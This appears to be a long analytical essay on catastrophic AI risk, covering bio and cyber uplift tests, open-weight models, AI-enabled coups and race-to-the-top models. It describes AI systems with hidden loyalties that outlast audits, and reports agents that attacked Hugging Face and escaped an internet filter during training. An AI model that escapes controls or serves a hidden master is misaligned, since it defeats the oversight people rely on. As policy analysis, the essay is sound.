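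The result also may not fully apply to newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

More recent evidence does not settle this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with the company's new model than with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The trial covered only written plans and was too small to produce statistically significant results. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.

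Researchers also disagree about how much practical difficulties protect against attacks. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that an attacker has to succeed at many steps in a row. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is less than 1%, and she expects the odds to stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps.

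That is reassuring for one attempt but less so for many. If AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 4.6%. Twenty independent attempts would then have a 61% chance of producing at least one success, up from 15%. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent and that no step can be retried. A group skilled enough for one difficult step is probably better than average at the others, and it may be able to repeat a step that fails.

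*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues neither confirms nor refutes this. Few participants finished, but they had only eight weeks, and a determined group could take longer or recruit someone with training. In other ways a real attack would be harder, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process.

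Restricting the best closed models would not remove the risk from open ones. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that open-weight models have biological abilities quite comparable to those of leading models, and that their safeguards are easy and cheap to remove. She also stresses that getting information is only one small step towards an attack. An open release therefore increases the number of people with expert advice much more than the number who could use it to cause a catastrophe.

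### Tests of cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, AI can carry out more of the attack itself, because the work takes place on computers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years.

The institute also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about twenty machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten attempts. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 before stalling, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than both.

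The best closed models can go further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind leading American models in a joint British and American evaluation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

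Cost is unlikely to limit the number of attackers. AISI estimates that a long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These tests overstate what the models could do against a well-protected target, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even a successful attack on a company would fall far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Five hundred groups with this ability might cause constant, expensive break-ins without endangering civilization. The many-hands argument would apply at full strength only if AI enabled something much worse, such as long power and water outages across many countries.

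### Whether wide access strengthens defence

Defenders can use AI too, which is an argument for letting many people have it. Bostrom mentions the view that openness lets more people work on countermeasures. AISI points out that organizations can run open models privately and adapt them to their needs, and that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. With an open model, a hospital could search its own software for weaknesses without sending confidential data to an AI company.

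Wide access makes everyone safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to find the same weaknesses as attackers, fix them before anyone exploits them, and get the fix to everyone at risk. They can plausibly do this for much software, because a company can send one fix to millions of machines. They are less likely to manage it for old equipment that nobody updates, or for disease, because vaccines take much longer to reach people.

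Defenders can also get much of the benefit without public weights. In Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its leading models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This would let selected scientists work on defence without giving attackers the same tools. But someone has to choose the defenders, and hospitals, small companies and poorer countries may have to wait. The case for publishing weights is strongest where these groups could do a lot to protect themselves with the model and it adds little to the worst attacks.

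### Whether society can adapt in time

Another reply is that dangerous capabilities will spread, but society will prepare first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a "preparation time", in which defenders with the best systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It estimates that this time has shrunk to between four and seven months for cyberattacks.

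For this to work, the leading developers have to discover the danger early and tell the people who can fix it. They also have to keep their model weights secure, since a theft could end the preparation time at once. Above all, defenders must be able to finish the necessary work in the months they have. In four months, they could repair many software flaws but not replace a country's old industrial equipment.

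Protection against biological attacks takes longer to build, but much of it would still work after a model became public. RAND's strategy has four parts: control access to dangerous information, screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, detect misuse early, and respond quickly to an attack and identify who carried it out. Only the first part depends mainly on controlling AI models. Governments have begun some of this work. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, and Britain is putting £100 million into its AI Biosecurity Lab.

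Bostrom doubts that the world can wait for a clear warning. In a bad case, someone might use a dangerous discovery within hours or days of its publication, while international agreements can take decades. He therefore wants protective technologies to come before the dangerous ones wherever possible. But if attackers kept the advantage after both kinds of technology had matured, this would only postpone the disaster, unless governments could reliably stop people from attempting an attack.

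If AI research sped up and open models stayed the same number of months behind the leading ones, defenders would have to prepare for much more progress in that time. A slow takeoff is likely to give more actors dangerous capabilities, but it also gives society a better chance to reduce the danger each actor poses.

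## Estimating the danger when one actor holds unchecked power

The danger from a single AI leader depends largely on how far AI could remove the checks on rulers, and on whether anyone could undo the result.

### Why rulers need other people today

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence.

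Past coups show how much seizing power depends on other people's cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with tiny forces. Hadshar gives the example of Ghana in 1981, where ten soldiers were enough, though ten soldiers cannot defeat an army. In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson explains such cases with Naunihal Singh's research on military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they tend to side with whoever they expect to win, and a small group can succeed if everyone else believes it already has.

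The need for cooperation can also bring a regime down. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed back power. Military coups almost never happen in established democracies, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time have had more success. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

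Forethought's argument is about AI far more capable than today's. Such AI would surpass top human experts in weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks, and could control robots that replace soldiers. It would make a coup easier if it were openly loyal to a leader, secretly loyal to someone, or available to only a few people.

### AI workers loyal to one leader

An AI system is "loyal" to someone, in this sense, if it follows that person's instructions even when they go against the law or the interests of the institution that uses it. Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but they could have loyalty built into an AI workforce from the start.

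This matters most in the armed forces. Suppose a government buys robots to replace some of its soldiers during a crisis with a rival state. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations they will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

Forethought expects leaders to want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, whether or not they are considering a coup. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which makes demanding obedience look legitimate. Davidson is not confident that the text of the US Constitution would rule out an army of robots loyal to the president, though he thinks such an army would clearly violate its intent.

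Automating civilian government could weaken other checks. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns investigated and leave supporters alone. Today, officials can delay such an order, refuse it or tell the press, but AI systems that had replaced them might obey it.

One objection is that armed forces adopt new technology cautiously and would examine these systems closely. Forethought agrees about the caution but expects competition between states to hurry them, especially if AI is producing new weapons quickly. Hadshar cites a Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, but one such system is far less than an automated army. A better reply is that a coup may need only part of the armed forces. Davidson suggests that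 10% could be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

This risk factor has the strongest argument of the three. It requires no secrecy and no large lead over other developers, and Davidson thinks it could produce a coup without the other two. But it does require robots that can do most of what soldiers do. If these arrive slowly, courts and legislatures will have years to decide whom the robots must obey.

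### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also appear to work for an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If the company used AI to develop its next models, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems the government relies on.

Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims, but these deceptions are basic and easy to discover. Detection and concealment should both improve, so it is hard to predict whether hidden aims will remain detectable. Forethought is most worried about a company far ahead of all others, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company and might lack access to the model and its training data. Two developers at a similar level could examine each other's systems.

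Davidson thinks a company executive who gave an AI model a hidden loyalty would face obstacles that a president acting openly would not. Someone might discover the loyalty years later with a better test. Armed forces also use many different systems and have their own security staff, so secretly controlling one AI model might not give the executive control of the weapons.

The executive would also have to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that anyone who had made an AI good at hiding its aims should worry that it was hiding some from them too. Even a 5% chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, and that companies may deploy AI widely despite such risks. He agreed that a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate. The danger from hidden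 loyalties is plausible but more speculative than the danger from open ones, because the plot could fail at more points.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

If many groups had equally powerful AI, they could use it to resist anyone who tried to take control. But Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall, because costs rise, because one project's research accelerates, or because a government merges several projects for security.

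Access could also narrow inside each project. Today, companies need to give many researchers access to their best models, but they could do without most of those researchers once AI does the research. They may also restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer employees, while the chief executive or senior officials insist on full access for themselves.

Suppose three companies each let 2,000 employees use their best model, and later each lets only five. Counting developers would again miss the drop, from 6,000 to 15, in the number of people who can use the strongest AI and might notice and report a plot. Forethought does, however, consider the risk significantly higher with only one developer.

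It is less clear what a small group could do with exclusive access. Davidson recalls studies in which AI came close to matching the most persuasive people, but he expects skill at political strategy to come later because it is harder to train. He is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup in a large country. He thinks the most obvious use of such access would be to help a leader get loyal AI systems into the government and the armed forces.

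Forethought also describes a group that uses its AI to secretly build its own military force. This would avoid the slow pace of official armed forces, but it assumes that superintelligence could design and produce decisive weapons quickly, with few people noticing. It is the most speculative of Forethought's routes to a military coup.

### Slower routes through wealth and information

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar describes three economic routes, all of which she calls "quite speculative".

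The risk that governments will stop depending on their citizens has the best historical support. Governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because workers pay taxes. Countries rich in natural resources often have less accountable governments, which can raise money without relying on taxpayers. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, democracies could become less accountable too. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, so the effect is not inevitable, but Norwegians' work still matters to their economy.

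A country or company could also outgrow everyone else. Human labour accounts for about half of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year, and whoever had a monopoly on AI workers could capture much of that. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have half of world output after about five years and 99% after about 25.

But this assumes that the growth advantage lasts for 25 years, when today's rivals are only months behind. Hadshar thinks the leader would need more than half of world GDP at the start. It would also have to give up some gains from trade and prevent its technology from spreading. A brief monopoly could make a company extremely rich without letting it outgrow the rest of the world.

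The third route is to claim resources in space before anyone else can reach them, and keep them permanently if they are easy to defend. Hadshar is unsure whether being first would help. If one probe left at half the speed of light and a rival probe left a year later at 60% of the speed of light, the second would overtake the first three light years away, before either reached the nearest star beyond the Sun. Nobody knows how easy it would be to defend a star system, so this route deserves less weight than the other two.

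AI could also interfere with what people know. Suppose two large AI companies want to merge, and worried citizens ask their AI assistants whether to oppose the merger. If those companies made the assistants, the advice may favour the merger, perhaps without anyone planning it. Secrecy would make it harder for people to see what was happening, and rapid change would leave them less time to respond. Those with the best AI could also aim persuasive messages or offers of help at individual legislators.

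Hadshar calls this the least studied of the dangers. People may be harder to manipulate than it would require, and she doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration of power by itself. It would mainly make the other routes harder to notice and resist.

### Resistance at home and abroad

Most powerful people would lose a great deal if one small group took control, so generals, judges, legislators and rival companies would have strong reasons to resist. Forethought sees this as a reason for hope. It also suspects that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, in which case even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts.

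This is a serious objection to the idea that extreme concentration is likely, but people with a common interest do not always act together. Generals who all oppose a coup may each stay silent because they think the others support it. Hadshar adds that if powerful people expect someone to take control, some may try to take it first.

Even a successful coup would leave its leader far from ruling the world, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today. The new ruler's reach would depend on the country. A coup in a small state with little AI could be terrible for its people without giving its leader much influence abroad, while a coup in the United States, or in China if it took the lead in AI, could affect everyone.

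Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would use a lead in AI to dominate the world completely. Its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would lower the price, and many Americans value trade and alliances. A dictator could force all the companies to charge the highest price that other countries would pay. But the dictator would also need a decisive lead over those countries to rule the world.

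### Why unchecked power might last

Davidson notes that dictators today have to share some power to protect themselves from revolt. Their regimes may still fall to an uprising or a foreign enemy, or break apart when the ruler dies. With AI that could do all the work of the economy and the armed forces, a regime might survive all of these. The result would be lock-in, a permanent or nearly permanent arrangement of power.

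If machines did all the work, people could not put pressure on the ruler by going on strike. If machines did the fighting as well, an uprising would have little chance. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup. This argument is convincing if automation is almost complete. But if the regime still needed a few thousand engineers to keep its power stations and chip factories running, those engineers could refuse to work.

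AI might also continue to carry out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, which would prevent a succession crisis. This is more speculative, because nobody has built an AI system that keeps the same aims for decades. The AI could drift from what the ruler wanted, but that would not necessarily return power to the public.

The lack of an outside rival would protect only a ruler who already controlled the world or had a decisive lead over every other state. Hadshar suggests that if AI let states make promises they could never break, a regime might use threats to make other states accept it permanently, even without such a lead. In most other cases, foreign governments could still put pressure on the regime or help its opponents.

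### Tyranny and a milder loss

The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A ruler with unchecked power could commit similar crimes, and if the regime could not fall, they might never end. How likely a ruler is to do this depends on their character and incentives, which require a separate judgement.

Life under such a ruler could also be comfortable. AI might produce so much wealth that most people would live better than the richest do now. Rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to silence or torture their opponents, though some might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

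Even then, a few people's values would shape the future. Hadshar asks what would have happened if the Romans' moral blind spots had become permanent policy. Most Romans accepted slavery, so a rich and peaceful world that kept their values might never have abolished it. If many groups shared power, it would be more likely that some of them would question the prevailing view and try something different.

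How much it matters that one actor holds unchecked power depends on what people value. Those who think everyone is entitled to a say in government will see a great injustice even if the ruler is kind, while those who care only about welfare may see little loss if the ruler can guarantee high welfare permanently. A comparison based only on deaths or GDP, the measures in Bostrom's definition of devastation, would not count the loss of a say in government.

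### Published estimates of the risk

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. Davidson has given rough figures in interviews. On AXRP he put the risk for the United States at 10%, about the same as his estimate for AI takeover, but called the figure "very made up".

He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their chief executives would try to increase their own influence. He was less sure that one of them would go as far as installing a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If two such steps each had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%, which he considered roughly in line with his 10% estimate. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or the president could carry out the coup. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance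 of at least one coup would be 19%.

Davidson also gave a figure of about 10% for the United States over the next 30 years, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI. He gave it in a July 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute, available as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He based the 10% figure on the rapid AI progress he expected and on what he saw as weak limits on AI companies and the president. Both interviews report one person's judgement, so they are not independent evidence.

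He gave no number when asked about the next five years. He would not expect a risk that soon without an intelligence explosion. But he could not rule out that AI would take over AI research within three years and that a few people would control superintelligence a year later. A coup might then follow within another year.

Davidson thinks the danger will be greatest while governments and armed forces are handing their work to AI, and could almost disappear afterwards if those AI systems reliably protect the balance of power. Most of the 10% risk might then fall within a few years, possibly between two elections. If it were instead spread evenly over 30 years, it would be about 0.35% a year and less than 2% over five years.

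The 10% estimate covers only the United States. Davidson thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, where the leader already controls most institutions and AI could make that control permanent. The estimate is also for any successful coup, which is more likely than a coup that leads to lasting world rule. If half of successful American coups led to lasting world rule, the chance of that outcome would be 5%, and if one in ten did, it would be 1%.

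## Judging whether a leader without close rivals would be careful

A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a new AI system and still finish first. A large lead gives a developer the chance to be careful, but it may have reasons to hurry anyway, and even a careful developer might not use its power well.

### Why close races make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster.

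A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1.

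With an enmity of 0.5, a small lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.5, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it could expect if the leader won. A larger lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

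A lead of 0.1 in the formula is the advantage a team would gain by giving up a tenth of all possible precautions. Nobody knows how many weeks that is for a real AI company. So the formula supports the claim that a larger lead allows more care, but we can't use it to work out how large a lead is enough.

### More teams and more information

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

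| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous mainly because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and the winner of a larger group is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

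Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is in a close race knows that a small cut in safety could decide it. But this result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model with a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how reliably a better score wins. A state whose score is 0.4 higher wins 60% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 98% at a decisiveness of 10.

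When luck helps decide who wins, it is usually safer for states to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm when states discover they are close. The earlier result holds only in races where a tiny advantage almost guarantees victory. A race to a sudden intelligence explosion might be like that, but a contest over several years of gradual progress probably would not be.

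A larger gap doesn't always help either, because its effect on safety depends partly on who is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that 2021 work by Eoghan Stafford and others found a larger gap safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe later concluded in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a moderately hostile or weak follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

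*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, found a similar problem in a model of two states. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race. If one is well ahead and fears losing control of superintelligence, it may pause while the other races on in the hope of overtaking it. The leader's caution then protects the world only if its lead outlasts the pause or it can stop the follower.

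In newer work on companies, crowded races are also dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, a firm reasons that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit it anyway, so it may as well try to win. The summary also says that when there are few firms, giving them more resources may make them safer, because they then have enough for both speed and safety.

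### What the models imply for a sole developer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no rivals loses nothing by waiting, so in their model it would always choose complete safety. Because this result depends on that assumption, the model is poor evidence that a real monopolist would be careful. A company loses revenue while it waits, and its investors and staff may want results.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) account for what firms lose by waiting. Two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by matching the speed of safety research.

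Both firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that is ahead may pause if safety research is close behind, even though pausing lets its rival catch up. But if safety research is far behind, the leader races on, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would remain for a long time. This is worrying for a fast takeoff, when safety research is most likely to be far behind.

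Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, but their equations can also be applied to one. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed would raise its profits by 20% a year, a rival's equal progress would lower them by 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as AI could. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10% a year if both race, and by about 5% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Both do better by slowing down if racing carries more than a 5% yearly risk of disaster.

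A sole firm would give up more by slowing down than a firm with a rival would. Its profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed and 10% at the speed of safety research, so it would slow down only if the yearly risk were above 10%. At a risk of 7%, a sole firm would race, while two firms might race or might both keep to the slower speed. A rival can therefore reduce what a firm gives up by slowing down, because each firm gains something when the other slows down too.

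The example assumes that a monopolist gains as much from better AI as a competitor does. A monopolist might gain less, because its customers could not switch to a rival. The example also counts a disaster only as lost profit, though executives presumably care about surviving it. Even so, the calculation shows that a company without competitors can still have reasons to hurry.

A leader that did slow down could get more help with safety research from each generation of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when development goes twice as fast, each generation can help with that research for only half as long before the next replaces it.

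### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants and had each choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

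The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled after the opponent had chosen it. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the one who was ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, which fits the idea that a lead encourages care. But this effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

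Winners also tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers, and players who began with an unsafe choice were more likely to make others later. If AI companies are similar, the one that gets far ahead may have done so by taking risks, and its habits might outlast the competition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that in markets where being first brings a large advantage, risk-taking firms may be the ones that survive. A game between two people is only weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees, but it is a reason to ask whether a leader got ahead by taking risks.

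### Losing the rivals who find faults

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition can also cause "races to the top". Companies examine one another's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and make their products safer if customers want that and can tell the difference. A single project would have no rival with both the skill and the motive to expose its mistakes.

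Customers are a weaker check on the worst dangers than on ordinary faults. If an AI assistant often deletes people's files, they will notice and switch to another, but they can't notice a flaw that will appear only when a much more powerful version controls a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* says a company that releases risky models could lose its reputation and its users' trust, but a monopolist's users might trust it less and still have no alternative.

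Some reasons for spending too little on safety have nothing to do with rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the developer or its customers, so the developer doesn't pay for it. In Tsoy's economic model (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, 2026), competing firms that build products on a language model generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The language model's supplier may spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to others. A sole AI developer would be in the supplier's position.

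Scrutiny from rivals seems the hardest of these checks to replace. A government can fine a monopolist for the harm it causes, but its inspectors could miss careless mistakes for the same reasons they could miss hidden loyalties.

### Racing against an absent rival

A leader may also keep racing because it believes, or finds it useful to claim, that someone is about to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence and that American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. They quote President Trump's claims that whoever wins in AI "wins" and that the United States is already ahead of China and everyone else, so he does not think that being ahead has ended the race.

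Forethought identifies a related problem with merging all Western AGI development into one project. The merger might lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time for a pause. But if governments had justified the project as a way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder. Teams inside the project might also compete with one another.

The effort to build the atomic bomb is a real case of a project losing the rival it had feared. The United States and its allies began work because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the project's haste to uncertainty about German progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

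In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents showing that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Los Alamos laboratory, but almost everyone else stayed. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July.

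The project did take some precautions. Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the scientists calculated that this was very unlikely. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he and others remained worried until after the test. The war with Japan was still going on, so the case doesn't show what a leader would do with no pressing reason to hurry. It does show that people can quickly find new reasons to hurry when one disappears, and people at an AI company would still have investors, their careers and scientific curiosity as reasons.

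### How much testing a lead can pay for

A lead gives its holder time because a follower must first catch up, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI. In a fast takeoff, even a large lead may be only a few months, and each month contains far more progress to check.

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead, about the average American lead over China, and both countries' AI research is running ten times as fast as before. A year's worth of progress at the old speed now takes about five weeks. If the leader stops for three months of testing after each such step, its lead shrinks by three months each time. A rival that does no testing will overtake it during the third round.

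AI could speed up some tests, such as searching a model for hidden aims, but not others, because some faults appear only after people have used a system for months. Even a careful leader in a fast takeoff might therefore have to choose between skipping tests and losing its lead.

### What leading developers did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. On 18 August OpenAI said it had taken a two-week pause from training aimed at deployment, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

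On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

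OpenAI did all this while Anthropic was close behind or level with it. That is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, in which a company with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. But OpenAI paused after its agents had escaped its controls, and the August pause lasted only two weeks. Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A monopolist's victims could still complain, but perhaps fewer outsiders could trace the cause.

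Anthropic has explicitly tied its caution to its competitive position. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the race model predicts. Anthropic may rarely have such a lead, since the top position has usually changed hands within weeks.

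In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. This could help, according to Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before others respond, which makes a mutual slowdown harder to maintain.

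Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. A company with that view might try to extend a longer lead rather than use the time for testing.

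These pauses don't show that a company without rivals would stop for at least as long. OpenAI stopped for two weeks despite having a competitor, but competition also gave it reasons to stop, since a company that causes a scandal can lose customers and staff to its rivals. Companies that blame competition for their haste may be sincere, but nobody can test the claim while the competition lasts. Records of how long the same company tested its models when it was well ahead and when it was behind would be more direct evidence, especially if it had chosen to wait before anything went wrong.

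## Judging whether a leader would use unchecked power well

A leader could take every precaution, build an AI that does exactly what it is told, and still use it badly. If nobody could overrule the leader, everyone else's welfare would depend on how much the leader cared about strangers and on what happened when the leader was wrong.

### The case for optimism

Optimists start by arguing that kindness might cost a ruler little. World output is now roughly $100 trillion a year. If AI made it a hundred times larger and one person controlled all of it, that person could give each of the world's eight billion people about $12,500 a year by giving away 1%. Hadshar points out that more than 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day.

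The ruler would need very little altruism to do this. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, someone whose income rose from $1,100 a year to $12,500 would gain about 240 times as much well-being as the ruler lost by giving up 1%. If eight billion people gained that much, even a ruler who cared about each of them a trillion times less than about himself would find the gift worth making.

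A secure ruler would have less need to repress opponents and might also be less ruthless in general. Davidson (2025) points out in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that many ruthless people behave badly because they gain from it, and a world leader with very advanced technology would have less to gain.

A leader with unchecked power would have time to think and excellent AI advisers. Hadshar allows that a leader who cared about doing right might bring about more moral reflection than would otherwise happen. A conscientious person might also take control reluctantly, if several companies were racing to build unsafe AI and letting the race continue seemed worse.

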